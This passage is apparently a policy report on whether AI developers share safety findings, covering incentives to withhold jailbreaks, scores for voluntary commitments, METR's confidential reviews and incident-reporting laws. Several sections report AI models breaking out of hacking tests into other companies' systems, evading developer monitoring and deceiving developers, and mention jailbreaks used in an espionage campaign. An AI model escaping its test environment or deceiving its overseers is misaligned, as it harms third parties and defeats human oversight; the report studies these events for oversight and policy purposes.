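Meserole's request is the best public evidence that the companies worry about this. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 made the worry more concrete, though they restricted access to the models, not warnings about them. There is no well-documented case of a developer withholding a warning for this reason. The Commerce Department could largely settle the matter by stating which kinds of defensive information need no licence.

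### Information that helps attackers

Sharing a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent is dangerous because any recipient could misuse or leak it. Detailed test results could also leak, and an attacker might use them to choose which model to try. The secrecy of the Forum's channel and of the bounty programmes for biological jailbreaks shows that developers act on this concern.

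The danger of sharing a flaw is a good reason to choose recipients carefully and delay publication, but seldom to tell nobody, because attackers may find the same flaw independently while a rival's model remains exposed. The developer can often share something less dangerous than the full finding. For example, a rival that learns that long invented conversations defeat safety training could start working on its safeguards without seeing the most effective prompt.

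### Reputation

A company that admits a problem first may look worse than competitors with the same problem, as Anthropic did after its disclosure about Claude Opus 4, and a legal safe harbour can't prevent the bad publicity.

Anonymous reporting helps when companies share among themselves, as in an ISAC, though with only six members it may be easy to guess whose model failed. Companies could also agree to publish results for the same test on the same day. A company must also weigh the embarrassment of admitting a problem against that of being found out, which OpenAI made worse by its delay over the Medicare portal. The risk of being found out discourages silence only if someone eventually learns of the event.

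### Six firms with six findings

Companies may withhold findings even when all of them would gain from sharing. In an example with invented numbers, six firms each hold one finding, such as a jailbreak that works on everyone's models. A firm that shares its finding loses 3 points, in legal risk, staff time and embarrassment, and each of the other five gains 1 point. If all six share, each firm gains 5 points and loses 3, which leaves it 2 points better off. But a firm that withholds its own finding while the others share gains the same 5 points and loses nothing.

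If all six firms share, each gains 5 from the others and loses 3 by sharing, for a net gain of 2. If nobody shares, each gets 0. The table shows one firm's result for each possible number of other firms that share. In the last column, a firm that doesn't share receives nothing from the others.

| Other firms that share | This firm shares | This firm withholds | This firm withholds, but only contributors get access |
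|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

With open access, withholding leaves the firm 3 points better off in every row. All six firms therefore withhold and get 0, although each would get 2 if they all shared.

Firms may choose differently when they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose they have new findings every month, and if one firm is caught withholding, the other five stop sharing for good. That firm gains 3 points in the month it withholds but loses 2 in every later month. Continuing to share is worthwhile if the firm expects the exchange to last at least 1.5 months beyond the current one, which is the case when each month has at least a 60% chance of being followed by another.

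This assumes that the others always notice withholding. If they notice it only half the time, the required chance rises to 75%, and if they notice it one time in ten, the required chance rises to about 94%. Low detection is realistic for AI, because a firm that never mentions a jailbreak gives its rivals no sign that it is withholding anything.

Giving access only to firms that contribute makes sharing worthwhile even in a single month if the other five contribute, because a firm then gets 2 by joining in and 0 by staying out. But if only two others contribute, it would give up 3 to receive 2, so a channel with too few contributors may never get started. A firm could also send in something trivial, give up only 0.5, and come out 4.5 ahead, unless someone checks the quality of contributions. Shutting out a firm that contributes nothing also leaves its users unprotected, which matters when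 attackers need only one weak model.

Legal protection reduces what a firm loses by sharing. If a new law cut that loss from 3 points to 1, firms that always caught one another withholding would need only a 20% chance of another month, instead of 60%, to have reason to share. In a single month with open access, a firm would still do better by withholding.

Real companies differ, and a developer sometimes benefits from sharing what it finds. A company that reports a distillation campaign may receive evidence about the same accounts in return, which would help explain why its rivals cooperated on distillation.

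### What happened in cybersecurity

Legal protection may not be enough to get companies to share. Under the 2015 Act, the US cybersecurity agency CISA operates Automated Indicator Sharing, a system that passes threat indicators between government bodies and companies. SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators fell by 93%. The Act's protections were in force throughout the decline.

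The inspector general attributed the fall in participation mainly to CISA doing too little to recruit and keep organisations that supplied data, not to fear of lawsuits. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that CISA blamed part of the fall in volume on a federal partner that had stopped sharing. According to SC Media, that partner had security concerns. So the system had depended heavily on a few large contributors, and one of them left over security, not antitrust. A system that has to keep recruiting suppliers is consistent with the six-firm example, though the findings do not prove that the remaining organisations were using shared data without supplying any.

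Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* describes an earlier review, which found that participation in the system and the volume of information shared had risen in 2019 and 2020, but that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats. Poor information gives every firm less reason to share. If each finding in the example were worth half a point to a recipient, a firm would lose half a point even when all six shared.

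CISA promised to revive the system, but in September 2025 DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* found that the agency, though it had met the Act's requirements, still had no final plan for the system's future. An agency can evidently comply with a sharing law even as sharing declines.

Sharing within private groups seems to have been less affected. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen much change in information sharing since the Act's long-term authority ended, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting or expanding. This fits the idea that companies keep sharing despite legal doubt when they expect to deal with each other again. If the same holds for AI, the Forum's six members could probably keep sharing without the Act, and the developers most likely to hold back would be those,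 like xAI, that have yet to join any standing exchange.

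## Why is it hard to check whether the pledges were kept?

A member of the Frontier Model Forum may eventually notice that a competitor never contributes anything, but outsiders have to rely mostly on what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that made the commitments, using the companies' own documents up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, both overall and for information sharing, but most of the information-sharing points came from belonging to relevant groups.

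### Scoring 16 companies

The White House text doesn't specify what a company must do to keep a promise, so Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and decided what evidence would satisfy each one. Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

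OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. The average is a rough figure, since eight companies whose main models make no images or audio automatically got all four points for watermarking. The abstract of Wang and colleagues' final version, published in October 2025, gives the average as 52%.

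Four of the 30 indicators cover information sharing:

- Nine companies got the point for sharing with other companies. The information had to be non-public, and the main purpose had to be safety rather than business.
- Two got the point for sharing with governments, which required non-public information and a lasting arrangement. Testifying to the Senate did not count.
- All 16 got the point for setting up or joining a forum that develops safety standards.
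- Seven got the point for belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information about risks. The forum had to restrict who could join and what members did with the information.

| Companies | Points out of 4 | Evidence accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 4 | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum (two points); membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI; giving the institute new models to test |
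| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | 3 | Membership of the Forum (two points); membership of the consortium |
| IBM, Salesforce | 2 | Membership of the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development; membership of the consortium |
| Stability AI | 2 | Commitments to share information about child sexual abuse material; membership of the consortium |
| Scale AI | 2 | Membership of the consortium; no evidence given for the other point |
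| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir | 1 | Membership of the consortium |

Scale AI's second point is probably a mistake. The summary of results gives the company a point for sharing information with other companies, but the detailed appendix gives it none because its partnerships were commercial. If the appendix is right, eight companies scored on that indicator, and Scale AI belongs in the bottom row.

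### Points for joining

Joining the Forum was enough to earn two of the four points. One was for sharing information with other companies, and the evidence for each of the Forum's six members is that it belongs to the Forum, "which facilitates information-sharing among companies". The other, for a forum that shares information about risks, also rests on membership. Every company got a third point, so a Forum member could get three out of four without showing that it had ever sent anything to anyone.

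The dates weaken this evidence further. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting documents on 31 December 2024, three months before the Forum announced its agreement on sharing. The Forum had organised some briefings by then, but they covered work its members had already published, and the indicator required information that was not public. The points may still be deserved. Anthropic privately briefed rivals on many-shot jailbreaking in 2024, which is the kind of act the indicator describes, but its entry in the appendix cites only its membership of the Forum.

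The evidence on sharing with governments is more concrete because OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum with the American institute. But the points were given for access to models, not for shared findings, so they don't establish that either company told the government anything.

In other cases the researchers were strict. Meta argued that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for this because the material was already public, though Meta still earned the point through the Forum. Cohere had worked with the security company Lakera on security standards, but the researchers judged the partnership commercial. Nvidia was helping a US defence research agency identify AI-generated images, but the researchers found no sign that the company had shared anything about risks.

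Forum members averaged 74% across all 30 indicators, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The two indicators that members satisfied by joining explain only about 5 points of the gap. Members also did much better where the evidence was easier to inspect. On rewards for outsiders who report flaws, for example, they averaged 75% and the other companies 10%. Members therefore seem to have better-documented safety work overall, which makes it somewhat more likely that they share information too.

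### What does a zero mean?

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may have shared nothing, or shared a great deal in confidence. The search could also have missed a document, since companies delete some pages and make others hard to find on their websites.

The researchers acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and that a company may not be free to disclose what it has told a government or another company. They still thought it fair to score companies on public evidence, because the promises were so prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. The scores are a reasonable measure of openness, but a low score is weak evidence that a company broke its promises.

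Google scored zero for sharing with governments, although Google DeepMind had reportedly given the UK's institute something close to early access to its models by April 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for that kind of access, but Google got none because the researchers did not count press reports.

An example with invented figures shows how much an outsider can learn from a company's silence. Suppose that 100 of 200 developers share what they learn about risks. Of those 100, 30 leave a public trace, such as a blog post that mentions a briefing. Of the other 100, 10 appear to leave one, perhaps by joining a forum and describing its aims.

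| | Public trace | No public trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Does not share | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Before looking for a trace, an outsider would put the chance that a given developer shares information at 50%. Finding a trace raises that chance to 75%, because 30 of the 40 developers with a trace share. Finding none lowers it only to about 44%, because 70 of the 160 developers without a trace also share.

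Silence would also do little to settle a disagreement about whether a company shares information. After finding nothing, someone who began 80% confident that it does would still be 76% confident, and someone who began at 20% would drop to 16%. Three silent years in a row would lower the original 50% to 32%, but only if each year were independent evidence. A company with a policy of never discussing its private warnings would be silent every year, so the later years would add little.

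Some traces of sharing are also stronger evidence than others. All 16 companies belonged to the institute's consortium, so membership doesn't distinguish those that share from those that don't. A company that had shared nothing would find it much harder to produce a post that names the recipient and describes the response, as Microsoft's did when it warned OpenAI about an attacker. If 30% of the developers that share left a trace like that, and only 1% of those that don't could, finding one would raise the chance that a developer shares from 50% to about 97%.

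If companies that share information nearly always left public evidence of it, finding none would suggest that a company had not shared. If 90% of them left such evidence, an outsider who found none could put the chance that a company had shared at 10% instead of 44%. A rule requiring companies to publish even a very short annual statement would therefore let outsiders infer something about those that published nothing.

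### Vague duties, hidden contents and missing totals

In July 2024, two press reviews marked the first anniversary of the White House commitments. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on technical work such as testing and watermarking, but it relied on the companies' brief replies. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw some good practices but thought the companies were "nowhere near" where they needed to be on governance and protecting rights.

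The other review was Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rated AI companies' safety work, told the newsletter that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly. The wording was so loose that even a reward programme that excluded many problems with a company's models "arguably complies". Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said companies published too little about their tests for anyone to judge them.

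Reviewers can disagree even about a programme with public rules. Transformer reported that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, and counted this as a broken promise. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment, saying it had expanded the programme to include such problems. A change after July 2024 could explain the disagreement, but the page Wang and colleagues cited dates from 2023. Information sharing is harder to judge because companies pledged to "work toward" it and the results are usually private.

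Companies have good reasons to hide a working jailbreak, but they usually also hide that they shared it, which is seldom necessary. An attacker would gain little from learning that Anthropic sent five warnings to other developers in March, if the contents of the warnings stayed secret. The date or recipient of a warning can occasionally give something away, for instance by letting an attacker guess that a particular company has an unfixed flaw, but companies could avoid this by publishing only the total number of warnings they sent each year.

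A total is still hard to interpret if nobody knows how much the developer could have shared. Ten warnings would be a good record for a developer that found 12 serious flaws and a poor one for a developer that found 500. The public almost never knows how much there was to share, and sometimes the developer doesn't either. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth break-in by a Claude model only after staff gathering material for METR in August came across test records that the first search had missed.

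In the wider search that followed, Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million records that this step flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. This is a far better basis for a total than most developers have published, but it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of itself. It also does not show how many less serious cases there were. To check whether Anthropic had shared everything it should have, an outsider would first have to agree with the company on which less serious cases mattered.

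The organisations that receive information from developers could publish some of it, but they seldom do. Rival developers are bound by the Forum's confidentiality rules. A testing institute needs the goodwill of the companies that give it access to their models, and some of what it learns may be classified. A business that hears about a break-in may not want its customers to know. When a recipient does publish, the material can be very informative, as the Australian emails about the Medicare portal were.

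Nobody has the job of checking, either. No one set up a way to monitor the White House commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out, which Wang and colleagues consider a basic flaw. The administration that obtained the promises left office in January 2025, and its successor has since reached its own accord. The OECD doesn't assess whether companies' answers about the Hiroshima code are true.

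Journalists, academics and campaigners who try to check the pledges have no right to see a company's records. For its 2025 indicator on incident reporting, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, cited material that companies had already published.

### Checks that would keep the contents secret

The least demanding check is a standard report. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish one six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each promise. They praise Anthropic for a web page that already lists its commitments alongside its actions, but stress that the page doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

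The most useful figure a company could report on information sharing would be a proportion, such as the share of serious findings it passed to at least one affected developer within 30 days. A count is easier to inflate, because a company can split one jailbreak into ten variants and report ten warnings. The Forum's severity scale would help with this if companies had to submit their ratings for review, but the figures would still come from the companies themselves.

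Recipients could confirm a developer's count of the warnings it sent. Suppose a developer reports that it sent 12 warnings to each of five rivals, and a neutral body asks each rival how many it received. If three answer 12 and two answer 4, either the developer exaggerated or some warnings never reached the right person. The second explanation is quite possible, as OpenAI's email to a public inbox about the Medicare portal showed. The neutral body would need only the numbers and perhaps the dates.

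Recipients can't report warnings they never received, so they could confirm that a developer sent 12 without knowing that it had withheld 30 others. They may also be inclined to vouch for one another, because six companies whose reputations depend on the same channel have little reason to complain publicly that one of them shares too little.

A developer could also prove when it wrote a warning by publishing a hash, a short code calculated from the text, on the day it sends the warning. Changing a single word would change the code, so if the developer released the warning a year later, anyone could recalculate the code and confirm that the text had existed on the original date. The hash would have stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from improving its account of a warning afterwards, but it would not show that anyone had received the warning.

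To find out what a company withheld, someone has to examine its internal records. An auditor could pick 50 random entries from the security team's log of jailbreaks, incidents and worrying test results, and ask for proof that the company had shared each one or had a good reason not to. If the company had improperly withheld 10% of the entries in a large log, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about 0.5% of the time. If it had withheld 2%, the sample would miss them about 36% of the time, so a rare but serious omission could easily go unnoticed. The auditor could then publish the result without publishing the entries. This check depends on the log being complete, and Anthropic's experience in August shows that even an honest company's log can be incomplete.

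### What METR learned from unpublished material

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence of what a confidential check can achieve. METR was assessing how dangerous Anthropic's models were, not whether the company had kept its promises to share information, but both tasks involve the problem of drawing public conclusions from private documents.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the complete report and the public version, along with other internal material. It could compare the two versions again for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. That time it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers of the public version could see that something was missing, but only METR could judge whether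 the omissions mattered.

Information left out of a public report can considerably change a reader's assessment. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version persuaded them that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

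Readers of the review learned that the private examples were worse than the public ones, but not what the private examples contained. A similar review of information sharing could reveal that a company had withheld several serious jailbreaks, or had warned its rivals promptly, without helping anyone attack a model.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they described their review as fairly light. If Anthropic's staff had left an incident out of that report, the reviewers would probably not have known. Anthropic also had the right to remove passages or block publication. It removed nothing, and after hearing from the company the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but none to their conclusions. But the public may never learn about a review that a company blocks, so the reviews published under such terms could look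 more favourable than the full set.

Anthropic has since changed the terms, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of training, was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to study this material and publish their reasoning. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its conclusions.

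The new terms still let Anthropic remove non-public information, and it did so in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers.

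METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, whereas people outside the Forum don't know this about the Forum's channel. Readers still can't check METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledged that much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

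METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite having access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A check on information sharing would probably need fewer redactions than the November assessment did. Knowing whether Anthropic told CAISI about an incident within three days, or at all, would not help a competitor train a better model. A company would have a stronger case for keeping the content of a warning about an unreleased model secret, but an auditor wouldn't have to publish that.

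Auditors would still depend on what a company records and what its employees feel able to say. A warning given over the phone may leave no record. At OpenAI, the dispute over the three dismissed researchers was partly about how one of them had communicated with METR. Whichever side's account is right, staff there may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but even then the company chooses which evaluators to admit.

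An auditor inside a single company also sees only that company's side of each exchange. That limit may be easier to overcome than it looks, because METR has already worked with several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Forum, took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four had removed anything important to its conclusions. An evaluator with similar access could look up a warning in the sender's records and check whether and when it appears in the other three companies' records.

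## Do mandatory incident reports fill the gap?

METR can read Anthropic's unpublished records only because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas a law can require every developer it covers to share information. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require some AI developers to report incidents. But the states define an incident so narrowly that developers probably would not have had to report most of the model break-ins of 2026.

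### The first US duty

The first US reporting duty for AI developers concerned plans and test results, not incidents. President Biden created it on 30 October 2023 in an executive order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order told the Commerce Department to make companies that were building the most powerful models, or intended to, keep the government informed about:

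- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attackers
- who held the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them
- how the models performed in tests that tried to bring out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results

Until the government had written guidance on such tests, companies had to hand over any results on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The duty initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

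The order required developers to report worrying test results even if nothing had gone wrong. This was close to what the companies had promised the White House three months earlier, when they listed dangerous capabilities among the subjects for sharing. If a model had broken out of a hacking test, the developer would not have had to file an incident report with the government, but the order would have covered the test results.

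The reporting section did not require officials to publish anything they received, so the public could not compare the reports with the pledges. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced the reporting requirement.

### Four sets of rules

California was the first state to require incident reports from developers of the most advanced models. It did so in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which they define identically as any of the following:

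1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

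A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

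The EU's AI Act has a broader definition. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act as defining a "serious incident" as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of general-purpose models must meet the Act's requirements, and they can show that they do by following a voluntary code of practice.

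| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same | Same | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to support a reasonable belief, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to support a reasonable belief that one occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
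| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What is published | Anonymised annual summary, first due in January 2027 | Anonymised annual summary, from January 2028 | Anonymised annual summary, first due by January 2029 | No regular summary required by the code |

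In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An ordinary report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert, stresses the differences, above all New York's 72-hour reporting deadline compared with California's 15 days. The disagreement matters little for incident reports, because all three states define an incident the same way and a developer that operates in all of them will work to the shortest deadline.

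Any developer above the computing threshold has to report, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to. The fines are also small, since $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over that revenue cutoff. The Illinois General Assembly ruled out private lawsuits over violations, as New York did, and in California only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

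### A break-in during an internal test

Suppose a developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. On 1 June the model gets onto the internet and enters another company's computer system. Nobody is hurt and the damage is modest. The developer finds out on 29 June. Does it have to report the incident?

Under the state laws, the first three kinds of critical safety incident drop out at once, because they require death, injury or a catastrophe. Only the deception category is left. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through that category for the break-in at Hugging Face soon after OpenAI disclosed it, and concluded that OpenAI might not have had to report it. They considered three questions:

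- *Did the model deceive its developer?* It may have, or it may just have used every available means to finish its task. If staff had left a connection open by mistake, as in Anthropic's first three cases, it would be hard to find any deception at all.
- *Was the test designed to bring out this behaviour?* Probably not. A hacking test is meant to produce hacking inside a closed environment, and nobody designed this one to produce an attack on a real company.
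- *Did the event demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because limited damage is a long way from 50 deaths or a $1 billion loss.

They may overstate the last difficulty. The category requires evidence of increased risk but does not require large harm, and the laws list unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. A model having done both is therefore relevant evidence. But all three conditions must be met, so a company that preferred not to report would have a reasonable argument.

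Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the developer has to know too much before it reports. It may take a long investigation to learn whether a model was being deceptive, or how much more dangerous it is than anyone thought, yet an incident report is supposed to give officials a reason to start investigating.

New York's RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A model built and tested entirely in California may therefore fall outside the law until it is released. If it attacked a server in New York before then, a court would have to decide whether it was "operating" there.

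The EU code is more likely to require a report. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists its deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. A developer must report even if it only has good reason to suspect its model was involved.

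The European answer is open to two doubts. First, the breach may not count as "serious". DLA Piper notes that many terms in the Act's definition are undefined or vague, and Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. Second, the rules may not cover an unreleased model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies its risk management duties throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Act's rules as binding on models released from August 2025, so a prototype that never reaches the market might escape them.

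Small changes to the facts change the answer:

| What happened | State laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses an open connection to enter a company's system | No report | Probably a report, if the breach is serious and the rules cover the model |
| The model also hides its activity from the developer's monitoring | Unclear | Same as above |
| The company is a hospital, and the intrusion injures a patient | Report, if the intrusion counts as a loss of control | Report, if the rules cover the model |
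| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Probably a report, on the same conditions as the first case |

The last row is perhaps the strangest result. If someone stole one of the world's most capable models, the developer would not have to tell any of the three states until the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe.

If the event does qualify, finding it four weeks late doesn't break any deadline, because the deadlines run from when the developer learns of it. Counting from 29 June, the report would be due on 2 July in New York and Illinois, on 4 July under the EU's five-day rule and on 14 July in California. A developer that monitors its tests badly therefore gets more time to report. The state laws counter this only indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify incidents. Developers write the framework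 themselves, and the state can fine them for not following it.

None of the state laws requires the developer to tell the company whose system the model entered, although data protection law or a contract might. California may forward a report to its legislature and governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but not to a hacked company. Even if OpenAI had reported the Medicare case to California within 15 days, SB 53 would not have required anyone to warn Australia.

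### No figures yet

No authority appears to have published figures on the reports it has received. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027. The state's web page for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists that date and no filed summary. New York's first summary will come one year after California's, and Illinois's will come two years after. If OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to California, nobody could obtain that report through a public-records request.

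The first summary will be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents, developers may have decided that every doubtful case fell outside the definition. Readers won't know which developer was involved in any incident it does list. Officials may keep the descriptions vague because so few companies can train models of this size that almost any detail could identify the developer. The law also forbids officials to include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

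A number would still improve on the Frontier Model Forum's channel, for which no figures exist, and it would come from an authority that has read the reports. California could make the number more useful by also publishing how many of the reports it received did not meet the definition, which would show how developers treat borderline cases.

### What the laws leave to voluntary sharing

Most of the information that developers pledged to share in 2023 and 2024 is outside the incident rules.

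A jailbreak does not have to be reported in any of the three states unless catastrophic harm, death or injury follows. The fourth kind of critical safety incident does not apply, because it covers a model deceiving its developer. A developer could find a single prompt that defeats every leading model's safeguards without having to file an incident report with the states. The espionage campaign that used Claude against about 30 organisations would not have been reportable either, as far as public accounts show, because nobody was hurt.

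None of the three state laws clearly covers a near miss like the one at OpenAI in May 2026, and the EU's definition of an incident also depends on actual harm.

The laws require more disclosure about early signs of capability. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. This second requirement is the closest equivalent to the duty that ended in January 2025, and it covers unreleased models.

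Requiring companies to summarise their assessments has two weaknesses. First, a company that carries out few assessments has little to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty tied to assessments, without minimum standards for them, gives companies an incentive to do fewer or do them badly. Second, the agency that receives the summaries might not pass them on. New York's law expressly allows officials to share them with other government bodies, while California's and Illinois's laws give that permission for incident reports but do not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because the federal government would take the lead if a summary revealed a threat to national security.

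None of the state laws requires developers or officials to warn other developers. If Anthropic reported a critical safety incident caused by a flaw that Google's models also had, Google would find out only if Anthropic chose to tell it.

Developers may still report more than they have to. California and Illinois encourage reports about less powerful models. In all three states, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. A company that finds an intruder in its network could report it this way, but officials are only required to review developers' reports.

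### Do broad duties discourage candour?

The Frontier Model Forum expects companies to share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty, and it would keep the reporting of near misses voluntary. It adds that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes the reports hard to compare, and that those who receive the reports may not be able to act on them.

The state laws are too narrow to be a good test of the claim that broad reporting duties discourage sharing. A company can discuss almost any jailbreak or near miss with its competitors without describing anything close to a critical safety incident. If sharing through the Forum stopped in 2027, these laws would probably not be the cause.

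The definition of a reportable incident fails the Forum's test of precision. Two honest companies could easily disagree about whether a model used "deceptive techniques" or showed a "materially increased" risk. The definition covers few events, and it is too vague for companies to be sure which ones.

Arnold and Llerena argue nearly the opposite about incentives. When reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose face more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. A duty that applies to everyone removes much of that disadvantage, because a report then shows only that the company obeyed the law. In the six-firm example, a fine for withholding would have the same effect if it exceeded the cost of sharing and the authorities were likely enough to discover the omission.

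A legal duty to report also creates a record that somebody can check. An outsider who learns of an unreported incident can seldom show that the company broke a voluntary pledge. Under SB 53, the attorney general can ask when staff discovered an incident, compare that date with the date of the report, and sue. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and makes companies keep, for five years, unredacted versions of the documents they publish. It protects safety staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their employer has broken the law, but its list of recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

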